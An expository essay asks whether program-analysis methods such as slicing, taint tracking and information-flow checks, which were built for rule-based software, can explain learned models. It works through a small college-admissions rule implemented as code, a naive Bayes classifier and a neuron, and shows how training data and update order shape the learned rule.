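# Can program analysis explain learned models as it explains rule-based software?

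## What it means to explain a decision by analysing the program

Program analysis is the study of how programs behave, based on either their code or their runs. Programmers use it to find errors, to trace a wrong result back to the instructions that caused it, and sometimes to prove that a program cannot fail in a particular way. These methods were developed for rule-based software, in which people write the decision rule as instructions. Many decisions now come from learned models. A learned model is also a program, but nobody wrote its decision rule, which depends on numbers that a computer calculated from examples. Can the older methods also explain learned models?

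Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, supply a case small enough to check by hand. A college decides on four yes/no facts about each applicant: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). It admits anyone who satisfies at least one line of this rule:

- W and G
- F and E and G
- W and F and E

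Four yes/no facts describe each applicant, so there are sixteen possible applicants, and the rule admits six of them. The same rule can be implemented as hand-written code, a naive Bayes classifier or a single artificial neuron, and later sections analyse each version.

### One rule, three programs

A program takes inputs, follows instructions and produces outputs. A programmer could write the college's rule like this:

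```
if W and G:              admit
else if F and E and G:   admit
else if W and F and E:   admit
else:                    reject
```

Anyone who can read the code can read the rule, because the programmer had to type it.

For a learned model, a developer writes a general formula and leaves some of its numbers, called parameters, open. During training, a computer goes through examples, such as past applicants' files and the college's decisions on them, and sets the parameters so that the formula's outputs match those decisions as closely as possible.

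A Bayesian network is one such formula. It has a graph of variables connected by arrows, and a table for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). In the simplest Bayesian network classifier, naive Bayes, the arrows run from the decision to each of the four facts, and the model treats the facts as independent of one another once the decision is fixed. The parameters are probabilities, such as the share of admitted students who had work experience. For a new applicant, the program combines them into a probability of admission, and the college admits the applicant if the result is at least one half. Shih and colleagues specified their college in this form, using probabilities they assumed. The three-line rule is not written anywhere in those probabilities, but it matches all sixteen of the classifier's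 decisions.

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, here is a neuron that implements the college's rule. It admits an applicant when

$$2W + F + E + 2G - 4 \ge 0$$

An applicant with work experience and good grades scores exactly zero and is admitted, while one with a passed exam and good grades scores only −1 and is rejected. The weights are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, but training would more likely produce long decimals that give the same sixteen decisions. A neural network joins many neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses networks whose inner neurons apply the ReLU function, which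 leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Shih and colleagues use "decision function" to mean the complete mapping from inputs to decisions, regardless of implementation. The code, the classifier and the neuron have the same decision function, so someone who could only submit applications and read the replies could not tell them apart.

### Reading code and running it

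Analysts can go further in two basic ways, which *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article about automated decisions, describes. With static methods, analysts examine the code without running it, while with dynamic methods they run the program on particular inputs and examine its outputs or internal state. An analyst who reads the admissions code can find three conditions that lead to a place without considering any particular applicant. To analyse the same program dynamically, the analyst submits one applicant and records what happens.

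Testing and reading code both have limits that matter for a fair comparison with learned models. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. It is easy to try all sixteen applicants, but forty yes/no facts would allow more than a trillion. Reading can miss errors too. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It remained for two years in code anyone could inspect, and the best commercial tools for catching that class of error missed it. There is also a limit in principle. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can establish, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of program behaviour. Analysts get around this by restricting the kind of program they look at, or by having programmers write code with analysis in mind. So rule-based software is much less transparent than people tend to assume when they complain about learned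 models.

### Four things an explanation might be

People who ask for an explanation of a decision can want different things. A programmer hunting for an error usually wants to know which steps ran. For an applicant with all four facts in her favour, the code's first test succeeded and the program returned "admit" without running the other two tests. (Program slicing automates this sort of tracing in large programs.) The applicant's trace is exact, but it depends on how the programmer arranged the lines. If the first two tests were swapped, her trace would run through first-time status, the exam and grades, and would not include work experience, although every applicant would still get the same decision. The neuron's trace is almost the same for every applicant: four multiplications, a sum and a comparison.

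A person affected by an automated decision may have little use for a list of the program's steps. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had turned down after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation she receives must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description meets that duty, according to the account of paragraph 59 in Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

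Such a customer more plausibly wants to know which facts about her mattered. Computer scientists have made that precise in two ways. One is the sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Barceló and colleagues illustrate it with a journal that rejects a paper for having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it. The applicant with all four facts has three sufficient reasons, one for each line of the college's rule, and they are the same three whether the college runs the code, the classifier or the neuron. Definitions differ slightly on whether a sufficient reason may include values it doesn't need. Barceló and colleagues allow the whole application to count as a sufficient reason for itself and then look for the smallest one. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020),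 which took the notion from Shih and colleagues and renamed it, excludes any set that would still fix the decision after losing a member.

The other precise version is the minimum change, the smallest change to an input that alters the decision. For yes/no inputs, Barceló and colleagues measure the size of a change by counting the facts that differ. Suppose a college rejects an applicant who passed the exam and has good grades, but who has applied before and has never worked. He would get in if he had work experience or if he were a first-time applicant. Each alternative changes one fact, so both changes are the same size by this measure. But he can look for a job, while he cannot undo his earlier application. *Explainability* (2024), a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, notes the same difficulty in criminal risk assessment, where people often cannot change the inputs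 that count against them.

These two notions are not mirror images. The college would still admit the applicant who has all four facts if any one of them were flipped. Rejecting her takes two changes, such as losing both work experience and good grades. An investigator who flipped one fact at a time would conclude that nothing in her application mattered. Darwiche and Hirth call a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and flipping a necessary fact on its own always changes the decision. The admitted applicant has no necessary facts, while the rejected applicant has two, because his only sufficient reason is that he has no work experience and has applied before.

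This kind of explanation also works for inputs that aren't yes/no. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) works through a small model that decides based on age and body mass index. The decision is yes for a person aged 42 with an index of 28. One justification is an age of at least 18 with an index of at least 27, and another is an age of at least 40 with an index of at least 25. Either justification guarantees a yes, whereas many popular explanation tools offer no such guarantee. *Explainability* describes one family of these tools, anchors, which sample the model many times to find a region of inputs where the decision *probably* stays the same.

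An auditor or a regulator may want to know what holds for all inputs rather than for a particular applicant. Kroll and colleagues use the standard term invariant for a fact about a program's behaviour that stays true whatever data the program receives. One invariant of the admissions rule is that nobody gets in without either work experience or good grades. Another is that changing a "no" to a "yes" never gets an admitted applicant rejected, a property that Shih and colleagues call monotonicity. It follows that having applied before can never help. Anyone can confirm both invariants by going through the list of sixteen applicants, but larger programs need a proof.

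Finally, someone might ask why the rule is what it is, for example why a college ever admits people who failed its entrance exam. If a committee wrote the rule, the answer is the committee's reasons for it. If the rule came out of training, the answer may be that the past records contained many admitted students who had failed, so training gave the exam little weight. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, separates this question from the earlier ones. A model's output depends on its input, while the function that the model computes depends on the training data and the training method. He gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate on darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training sets made up mostly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data narrowed it considerably. Studying how one photograph led to one output would not have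 revealed this cause. Answering any of these questions also doesn't establish that a rule is a good one. *Explainability* points out that one can describe exactly how a criminal risk model uses the ages of 24 and 40 as thresholds and still not know why they should be there.

### Training code, training data and trained model

It is clear what to analyse in hand-written software, but with a learned model we could analyse the training code, the training data or the trained model itself. The college's training code might be the same file that a bank or a hospital uses. Its training data is the records of past applicants, and its trained model, the admissions neuron, consists of five numbers and the formula they go into.

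Confusing them causes trouble in debates about transparency. Kroll and colleagues warn that disclosing a machine learning system's source code teaches a reviewer very little, because the code shows the learning method and not the rule that came out of the data. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* instead treats the dataset and the network's overall design as the real source code of a neural network. In Karpathy's account, training "compiles the dataset into the binary", the machine-readable file that a computer runs. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but programmers can usually read the source code of ordinary software and predict a good part of its behaviour, and nobody can do that with a million training examples.

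Which object to analyse depends on what one wants to know. The steps, the inputs that mattered and the invariants are properties of the trained model, so an analyst can study them without the training records. Explaining why the model learned its rule requires the data and the training code. Findings about one object do not automatically apply to another. For example, additional records might shift the neuron's weights slightly without changing any of the sixteen decisions.

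### Only a program, or no rule to read

Researchers start from two opposed positions. One is that a trained model is only a program, so the tools for analysing programs apply to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary, its architecture to the machine that runs the binary, and its neurons' values during a run to the program's memory. He argues that nobody can understand a large program by going through its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. But engineers can understand large compiled programs, because the code is a finite description of what happens on all those inputs, and a network's parameters are a finite description too. Joshua Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) argues more broadly that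 people can always understand a software system at a higher level, through its design and operational goals. In one respect, networks are even easier to analyse than ordinary code. As *Software 2.0* points out, a typical network performs the same amount of computation on every input, so it cannot get stuck in an endless loop, which is a standing problem in the analysis of ordinary code.

The opposing position is that a trained model's code contains no rule to read. In ordinary software, a person turns a goal into source code, which becomes a binary. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes training as going straight from the goal to the parameters, without "anything like source code in the middle". There are no variable names, no comments and no author to consult. *Software 2.0* is enthusiastic about neural networks but concedes that,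 although they work well, it is very hard to tell how. It expects many fields to face a choice between a 90 per cent accurate model that people understand and a 99 per cent accurate one that they don't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in an essay on interpretability that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were inscrutable black boxes.

Olah gives both sides arguments without contradicting himself. He treats the missing source code as something to reconstruct, and he expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. Both sides accept that the parameters determine every output and that nobody wrote the rule. They disagree about whether analysing the parameters produces anything a person can use. Judging by the admissions neuron, that depends heavily on the kind of analysis. A tool that traces dependencies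 would correctly report, for every applicant, that all four facts entered the sum. A tool that computes sufficient reasons would return exactly the same result for the neuron as for the hand-written code.

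## Tracing dependencies in rule-based software

A programmer who finds a wrong value in a program's output usually works backwards from the line that set the value to the lines that supplied what it used, and so on until she finds the mistake. An earlier study by Weiser had found that experienced programmers do something similar in their heads, and in *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1984) turned this habit into an algorithm. He used the term "slice" for the part of the program found by such a search.

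The college's rule can serve as the example again, this time in a program that also prints an address label for the decision letter:

```
1  read W, F, E, G, postcode
2  label = postcode
3  admit = no
4  if W and G: admit = yes
5  else if F and E and (W or G): admit = yes
6  print label
7  print admit
```

Lines 4 and 5 admit the same six of the sixteen possible applicants as the earlier code. The program also reads a postcode, so a rejected applicant might suspect that his postcode counted against him. A slicer (a tool that computes slices) can determine whether it did without running the program.

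### Data and control dependencies

The slicer begins by listing dependencies, the links by which one part of the program can affect another. A data dependence runs through a variable. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) defines it as holding when one line sets a variable, another uses it, and the program can get from the first line to the second without setting that variable again on the way. Line 6 depends on line 2 through `label`. Line 7 depends on the two assignments of "yes" in lines 4 and 5, and also on line 3, because if an applicant fails both tests, the program reaches line 7 with the original "no" still in place.

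A statement has a control dependence on a test when one outcome of the test guarantees that the program will reach the statement, while another outcome may cause the program to miss it. The assignment in line 4 has a control dependence on the test "W and G". So does the test in line 5, since the program reaches it only when the test in line 4 fails. Line 7 has no control dependence, because every run ends there.

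A program's dependence graph has a point for each statement and each test, and an arrow from cause to effect for each dependency. Tip explains that slicing is a reachability problem on this graph. The slice consists of every point from which a chain of arrows leads to the chosen line.

### Slicing backwards from the decision

A slice starts from what Weiser called the slicing criterion, which is a line and the variables of interest at that line. Here it is line 7 and the variable `admit`. The slicer follows data dependencies back from line 7 to lines 3, 4 and 5, which set `admit`. Each sets it to a fixed "yes" or "no", so the data dependencies end there without reaching any facts about the applicant, which affect the decision only through the tests.

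The slicer therefore adds the tests that control those assignments. They use W, F, E and G, which line 1 supplies. Another round adds nothing, so the search stops. It always stops because it continues only if a round adds at least one line, and a program has a finite number of lines. The slice contains lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 and omits lines 2 and 6. Line 7, the print statement, is optional, and Weiser's algorithm leaves it out because nothing depends on it.

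This proves that the postcode cannot affect the decision. Weiser defines a slice as a smaller program made by deleting lines from the full one. For every input on which the full program halts, the slice must give the chosen variables the same values at the chosen line as the full program does. Line 1 still reads the postcode, but no other line in the slice uses it, so two applicants who differ only in their postcodes must get the same decision, even if nobody has tested those postcodes. In a program with loops, the condition about halting would matter, because the postcode might determine whether the program finished.

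The proof covers only the program. If schools in some postcodes give worse grades, postcode may still predict who gets in.

The same graph can also be traced forward. A forward slice from line 2 contains everything the label can affect, which is just line 6. An auditor who wants to know where sensitive data ends up would start with a forward slice.

### Following one applicant

A static slice is computed from the code alone and covers all inputs, so it is the same for every applicant. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, argued that programmers usually want something narrower because they are investigating one run that went wrong. Their dynamic slice preserves the program's behaviour for a single input. To compute it, the tool records the instructions in the order they ran, then traces back from the chosen value. At each step it finds the last instruction that set a variable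 and the tests that let that instruction run.

For an applicant with work experience and good grades, line 4 is the last to set `admit`. It runs because the test "W and G" is true, and line 1 supplies W and G. Her dynamic slice leaves out line 3, because line 4 replaced its "no", and line 5, which never ran. That leaves lines 1, 4 and 7. Line 7 is the line of interest, which Korel and Laski always keep because in their experience programmers get lost without it. The slice explains her admission well because the only facts it uses are W and G, which together form a sufficient reason for admitting her.

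The match between slices and sufficient reasons is partly luck. Suppose another applicant has everything except work experience. She fails the test in line 4 and gets in through line 5, so her slice contains both tests, which mention all four facts. Yet her sufficient reason is that she is a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades. Her lack of work experience made no difference, since an applicant with experience would have got in at line 4. A dynamic slice contains what the program checked on its way to the decision, which may include facts that don't affect the outcome.

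Dynamic slicing helps most when the code alone allows many possible dependencies. An array is a numbered list of values stored under one name. Static slicers of the time treated a whole array as a single variable, because it is often impossible to tell from the code which element a line will read or change. In a recorded run, the element is known. Korel and Laski give the example of a sorting program that receives the numbers 2 and 4, already in order. The dynamic slice for the second number contains only the line that reads the input and the line that prints the result.

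Some evidence suggests that tracing dependencies works on real errors. Zhang, Gupta and Gupta, in *A Study of Effectiveness of Dynamic Slicing in Locating Real Faults*, studied 19 reported bugs in widely used programs. Slices that followed only data dependencies contained 12 of the faults. The other seven required control dependencies as well.

### Rejections and branches not taken

Dynamic slicing doesn't explain why the program rejected the applicant from the previous section, who passed the exam and has good grades but has applied before and has never worked. He fails both tests, so neither assignment of "yes" runs. The last line to set `admit` is therefore line 3, which no test controls. His dynamic slice contains only "admit = no" and "print admit", so it omits both of the tests he failed.

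This slice meets the definition, because a program consisting of those two lines would reject him. But it contains no information about him, and all ten kinds of rejected applicant get the same two lines. The decision came from assignments that did not happen, while the method traces only what did happen. The sorting example has the same gap. The 4 stayed in second place because it was not smaller than the 2 when the program compared them, but that comparison is not in the slice.

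*Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors* (Zhang, Tallam and colleagues, 2007) describes a bug in the file compression program gzip that closely resembles the rejected applicant's case. One line sets the variable `flags` to zero, and a later line should change it if the program has saved the file's original name. Because of an earlier mistake in the code, the test for whether there is a name to save wrongly comes out false, so the program skips the change and writes out the zero. The dynamic slice of the wrong output contains the line that set `flags` to zero, but not the mistake. None of the 19 faults in the earlier study was of this kind, so such faults may be fairly rare in debugging, but the same problem arises with every rejection in a decision-making program whose default is "no".

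One remedy is relevant slicing, described in *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging* (Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács, 1999). A relevant slice also includes statements that did not affect the value but could have if they had turned out differently. For the rejected applicant, it adds both tests, because either could have changed the "no" to a "yes", and the four facts about him that the tests use. Including all four facts is far better than including none, although two of them, the exam and the grades, were in his favour.

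Relevant slices can include too much, because the tool has to work out from the code what *could* have happened and includes statements when in doubt. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed rerunning the program on the same input, forcing one test to come out the other way, and checking whether the value of interest changes. In gzip, forcing the test that guards `flags` changes the output, which confirms the dependency. On the admissions program, forcing either test turns the rejection into an admission, so the result is the same as with relevant slicing. The results differed on larger programs, when they tried both methods on nine errors in four Linux utilities, all chosen because ordinary dynamic slices missed them. The relevant slices had between 48 and 963 statements. The slices built by forcing tests had between 4 and 103, and all nine contained the error.

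To reach those small numbers, the tool also removed statements whose values were probably correct. For most of the errors, a person also had to confirm that some remaining values were harmless, up to 15 times for one error. In the experiment, that person already knew where the error was. Recording the dependencies slowed the programs by a factor of 18 to 155.

Forcing one test at a time can also miss dependencies. Suppose a programmer splits line 4 into two tests, one inside the other, first for work experience and then for grades. If an applicant has neither, forcing the first test to succeed makes the program run the second, which fails, so the answer is still "no". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nested tests can cause their method to miss dependencies, but they did not encounter such a case in their study.

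### Taint tracking and implicit flows

Taint tracking starts from the inputs instead of the output. The tool marks chosen data as tainted and, as the program runs, also marks values computed from that data. A sum, for example, is tainted if any of the numbers in it is. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) describes the technique's main use in security. If untrusted data from the internet is about to determine which instruction runs next, someone is probably attacking the program, so the tool halts it.

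If we taint the postcode in the admissions program, the mark passes to `label` and appears on the printed label, while `admit` remains clean, as it should. But `admit` also remains clean if we taint work experience, first-time status, the exam and the grades, even for applicants who get in. The program uses these facts to choose whether to put a fixed "yes" or "no" in `admit`, but never copies the facts themselves there.

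*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes with a value, from implicit flows, in which the value affects whether some other instruction runs. In one example, a program sets *y* to 1 and then sets it to 0 if *x* is 0. If *x* can only be 0 or 1, *y* always ends up equal to *x*, although no instruction copies one to the other. When *x* is 1, the second assignment does not run, but someone who sees *y* can still infer *x*.

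A taint tracker can deal with part of this by passing a test's marks to everything the program assigns under that test's control. An admitted applicant's "yes" would then carry the marks of the facts in the test. A rejected applicant's "no" would still have none, because the program assigned nothing under either test. Schwartz and colleagues explain that no purely dynamic method can do better, because finding out what a test controls requires comparing several paths through the program, and a single run follows only one.

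Denning and Denning avoided the problem by checking the code before it runs. The programmer declares which variables are confidential, and the compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) checks every assignment and test, including those in branches that a given run would skip. It rejects the program if confidential data could flow, explicitly or implicitly, into anything that is not confidential. They proved that only secure programs pass this check. If the college declares the postcode confidential and the decision public, the admissions program passes, as long as the label and its printout are also confidential. If someone later added the postcode to the test in line 5, the program would fail the check, and the college would find out before any applicant was affected.

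Following implicit flows can also produce far too many links. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-flow Relationships* (2021) cites a tool by Clause and Orso that finds the inputs responsible for a crash. When they made it follow control dependencies, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. Another tool, which finds mistakes in configuration files, flagged nearly every setting as the root cause.

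Loops are one reason. Web addresses write some characters as a percent sign followed by two digits, and a program that decodes them has to skip ahead when it meets a percent sign. Its position counter then depends on that percent sign, and because the program uses the counter to fetch every later character, all of those characters inherit the mark. These links are real, but they don't help anyone find out where a particular character came from. The 2021 paper introduces a system called Conflux, which limits how much code each condition can mark and has a special rule for loops. On 43 of 48 tests, it beat the existing methods on a score that combines the share of reported links that are right with the share of right links that are found. Many tools ignore control flows, and their developers accept that they will miss some real dependencies. In a program like the admissions code, such tools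 would miss every dependency that matters.

### Why a slicer keeps too much

Weiser proved that no slicer can always return the smallest possible slice. He imagined a program with an arbitrary calculation just before an assignment. The smallest slice includes the assignment if the calculation ends, and leaves it out if the calculation never ends, because the program then never reaches the assignment. A perfect slicer could therefore determine whether any calculation will ever end. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

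Rice's theorem, mentioned in the previous section, extends that result from halting to practically any question about what a program does, including "Can the postcode affect the decision?" That question is still answerable for the seven lines above, but any tool will fail on some programs, and its designers can choose only how it fails.

Designers build static slicers to keep every line that the analysis cannot rule out as affecting a value. The analysis is therefore sound, meaning that it never misses a dependency that can occur when the program runs, though it may report impossible ones. A reader can conclude that a line missing from the slice cannot affect the value, but not that every line in the slice can.

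A person can easily see that some of the alarms are false. Denning and Denning's check rejects a program that would leak a secret only if *x* were both zero and not zero. Programs also often clear memory by combining a value with itself in a way that always gives zero, and a basic taint tracker marks that zero as tainted if the value was. Some tools make an exception for this.

Loops can cause subtler mistakes in slicing. Weiser gives an example in which a loop chooses between two branches on each pass, and the program finally prints *X* + *Y*. One branch sets *X* to 1 and the other sets *Y* to 2. A constant *A*, set before the loop, can influence the choice of branch, but only after both branches have run, when the total is already 3 and will stay 3. A careful reader can see that *A* doesn't affect the output, but Weiser's slicer keeps it because a chain of dependencies connects the two.

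Pointers cause more trouble in practice. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of other data. When a program writes through a pointer, the slicer has to count the write as a possible change to any data the pointer might refer to. In the gzip example, static analysis cannot establish that a later write goes to a different part of the output than the two characters under investigation, so it adds dependencies that can never occur. Missing code has a similar effect. If a program calls a routine whose code is unavailable, Weiser's slicer has to treat the routine as using and changing every variable it can access.

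### How large the slices are

These precautions make slices large. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covers every slice of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer in that study, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. In the largest program, a slice of that size would be about 45,000 lines long.

Programs call the same function from many places. A crude slicer does not distinguish between these calls, so it treats data as if it could enter a function through one call and leave through another. Slicers that ignored this distinction produced slices 50 per cent larger. Better information about pointers had far less effect on average, although pointers can badly degrade individual slices.

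A slice of just under a third of the program is a good result for an auditor who wants to know what *cannot* affect a decision, because a tool has proved that the other two thirds can't, and nobody had to read them. But a slice of 45,000 lines doesn't explain to a customer why she was turned down. Dynamic slices are often much smaller, but not always small. In the study of omission errors, the ordinary dynamic slices ranged from 6 statements in gzip to 946 in flex, a tool of about 10,000 lines that programmers use to generate text-processing code. The run that produced the largest slice executed those 946 statements about 83,000 times in total.

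### What makes a slice readable

Slicing the admissions program, though, gives a result that an applicant could use. This is partly because the dependencies are sparse. Most lines affect only a few others, so a slice can leave some out. The variables also have names that mean something outside the program. A slicer doesn't need these names (the tool that Zhang and colleagues built works on compiled programs, which are just machine instructions), but a reader does. If the code used `v1` and `v4` in place of W and G, the slice would be equally correct, but the applicant would learn only that she got in because of `v1` and `v4`. Finally, the branch conditions can serve as reasons. "If W and G" is an instruction to the computer, but an admissions officer could also say it to an applicant.

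One objection is that a large conventional program, such as an old banking system, may be no easier to explain than a learned model. Such programs can have millions of lines, written by people who left long ago, with misleading names and tests whose purpose nobody remembers, and a slice can have 45,000 lines. The measurements give this objection considerable support. For one of the nine omission errors, in the search tool grep, the researchers worked out by hand which steps led from the mistake to the wrong output. Even with everything irrelevant removed, this chain had 93 statements, and the program went through them almost 1,200 times.

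The usual reply is that size is a different kind of obstacle, because a person can work through a large slice a piece at a time. They can choose an intermediate variable, slice again from there and get an equally exact answer to a smaller question. Each step is a test or an assignment that somebody wrote for a purpose. Negative results also hold however large the program is, so if the slice leaves out the postcode, the postcode is irrelevant. This reply seems partly right, but it assumes that the program has sparse dependencies and meaningful steps, and being rule-based doesn't guarantee either.

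Dependency tracing is more useful for rules that branch than for rules that add up all their inputs, even when people wrote the rules. For example, a committee could turn the admissions neuron's weights into a points system, with two points each for work experience and good grades, one point each for a first application and a passed exam, and a place for everyone with at least four points. This would be rule-based software because people wrote the rule, but a slicer would do no better with it than with the neuron.

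## How training data becomes part of a learned model's rule

A committee that writes a points system can say why work experience is worth two points. The admissions neuron also gives work experience a weight of 2, but that number came from past applicants' records. The same training code could have produced a different number from different records. This matters for the popular proposal to make operators of opaque automated decision systems publish their source code.

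### What source code leaves out

Kroll and colleagues object that a machine learning system's code shows the learning method, not the rule. However well reviewers read the code, they won't find the rule there to compare with the law or the operator's promises. Some systems also keep learning after every decision, so any rule published for them is immediately out of date.

French law requires the government to publish the source code it uses. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* expects publication to be very helpful for rule-based systems and possibly much less so for machine learning. The social network X has published code of both kinds. Its 2023 release contained manual filters, which critics described as tangled, according to PPC Land's *x exposes algorithm secrets*. By the January 2026 release, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language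 models) had replaced the hand-written ranking rules. xAI, which developed the transformer, said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as LexisNexis reported. A reader of the 2023 code could at least find a filter and ask why it was there. In the newer system, the transformer ranks posts using weights set during training.

### Thirty-one exam results

The admissions example shows how much a rule can depend on the records. Suppose the college trains its naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 past applicants, of whom it admitted 300 and rejected 700. Among those admitted, 120 (40 per cent) had passed the entrance exam, compared with 105 (15 per cent) of those rejected. The classifier calculates each applicant's odds, the probability of admission divided by the probability of rejection, and admits anyone whose odds are at least 1. Passing the exam multiplies an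 applicant's odds by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67.

Now take a first-time applicant who has work experience and passed the exam, but has poor grades. The overall admission rate and her other three facts together contribute a factor of 0.4854, so her odds are

$$0.4854 \times \frac{120/300}{105/700} = 1.294$$

and she gets in. If 31 more of the rejected applicants had passed the exam, making 136 out of 700, her odds would be

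$$0.4854 \times \frac{120/300}{136/700} = 0.999$$

and the college would reject her. The other fifteen kinds of applicant would get the same decisions as before, so the rule has lost exactly one line, "W and F and E". Both of the remaining lines require good grades, which means that the college now rejects everyone with poor grades. Nobody chose that policy, and no line of code changed.

The 31 applicants need not resemble her in any other way. Naive Bayes counts exam passes among rejected applicants separately from their other features, so all 31 could be people who had never worked.

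*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) examines how far someone can change the probabilities in such a classifier before its decisions change. Any number of exam passes from 18 to 135 among the rejected applicants gives the same sixteen decisions. At 136, the applicant with poor grades loses her place. At 17, the college starts to admit people who passed the exam and have good grades but have applied before and never worked. So most changes to these records don't affect the rule, but at either end of the range a single exam result can change it.

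### Publishing the parameters as well

Operators could publish the trained parameters too. The naive Bayes classifier has nine probabilities, and a reviewer who had them could work out all sixteen decisions and notice that a line had disappeared. That would answer anyone who thinks learned rules can't be inspected, but Kroll and colleagues already think they can be. They suggest, for example, that a program could recompute each decision with the person's gender reversed and confirm that the result stays the same, which works even if nobody can read the rule.

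People can learn more from reading the parameters of some models than others. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many decision systems use simpler learned models, such as decision trees, which are easier to interpret than neural networks. A decision tree is a series of questions, much like the `if` lines in the admissions code. Publishing a large network's weights discloses the model just as completely, but the reader gets millions of unnamed numbers.

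Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that disclosing a model's variables and weights is not enough, because they may not reveal bias in the training data. A weight on race or gender can also look discriminatory even when it is there to correct for biased records. He therefore wants operators to describe the source, scope and quality of their data. In weather forecasting, one of his examples, learned models have done very well but may handle rare extremes poorly because past records contain so few of them.

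The college's published parameter for poor grades has a similar problem. It is 3 per cent because nine of the 300 admitted applicants had poor grades, but it would also be 3 per cent if 9,000 of 300,000 had. With only nine such applicants, a small change in the data can change the rule's decisions. If three of the nine had earned good grades, the odds for the applicant above would fall to 0.86, and the college would reject her without any change in the exam results.

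Publishing the records themselves would expose the applicants' private information. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) concludes that full transparency is feasible, at least for now, only towards oversight bodies, and he also worries that people would game a published model. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* argues that disclosing code or data is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, and that reviewers should ask how its designers chose their requirements and checked that the system met them. Such a review would help with the college's classifier only if somebody had thought to require that applicants with poor grades keep a chance of admission.

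### Counting records

The training method determines whether an auditor can trace a parameter back to particular records. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes learning in naive Bayes as "an almost trivial matter", because the program only adds to its counts each time it reads a record. The figure of 15 per cent is 105 divided by 700, and a clerk could check it by fetching those 700 files. A clerk could check the probabilities in a larger Bayesian network the same way if every record includes a value for every variable, because each probability is then a share of an identifiable group of records.

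One record still affects several parameters. If the college adds another rejected applicant, the 700 becomes 701, and every rate for rejected applicants shifts slightly. But anyone can redo these sums, the order of the records makes no difference, and removing a record means subtracting it from the counts.

The clerk can't check a probability by counting files if the network has a hidden variable, one that no record contains. Suppose the college wants its model to include motivation, which nobody wrote down. A common method, expectation-maximisation, starts from guessed probabilities and uses them to estimate how likely each past applicant was to be motivated. One file might then count as 0.7 of a motivated applicant and 0.3 of an unmotivated one. These fractional counts give new probabilities, which change the fractions, and the program repeats the process until the numbers settle. Each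 record's contribution therefore depends on all the other records, and different initial guesses can lead to different results.

### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program makes a prediction for a training example, measures the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A plain yes or no gives no indication of which direction that is, so during training the admissions neuron outputs a probability of admission instead, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the applicant's score. A score of zero gives a probability of one half. After each example, the program updates every weight:

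$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p - y)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies, $y$ is 1 if the college admitted this past applicant and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. The bias follows the same formula, with an input that is always 1.

Suppose the neuron has the weights and bias from the first section (2 for work experience, 1 for a first application, 1 for the exam, 2 for grades, and a bias of −4). The next record describes a first-time applicant with work experience, a passed exam and poor grades, whom the college rejected. Her score is 0, so $p$ is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bias and the weights for work experience, first application and exam all fall by 0.05. The weight for grades stays the same because her input for grades is 0.

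Her score drops to −0.2, as intended. But the score of someone with only work experience and good grades also drops, from 0 to −0.1, and the score of a first-time applicant with a passed exam and good grades but no work experience drops from 0 to −0.15. The neuron now rejects both applicants, whom it used to admit, because of a record about someone else. The round weights put all three applicants exactly on the threshold, which exaggerates how easily decisions flip but not how far the effects of one record spread.

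The order of the records matters too. Suppose the program next reads the record of a first-time applicant whom the college admitted with a passed exam and good grades but no work experience. After both updates, someone with only work experience and good grades has a score of about 0.007, so the neuron admits them. If the program reads the same two records in the opposite order, that person's score is about −0.007, and the neuron rejects them. The size of each step depends on the current prediction, which depends on the weights from the previous update.

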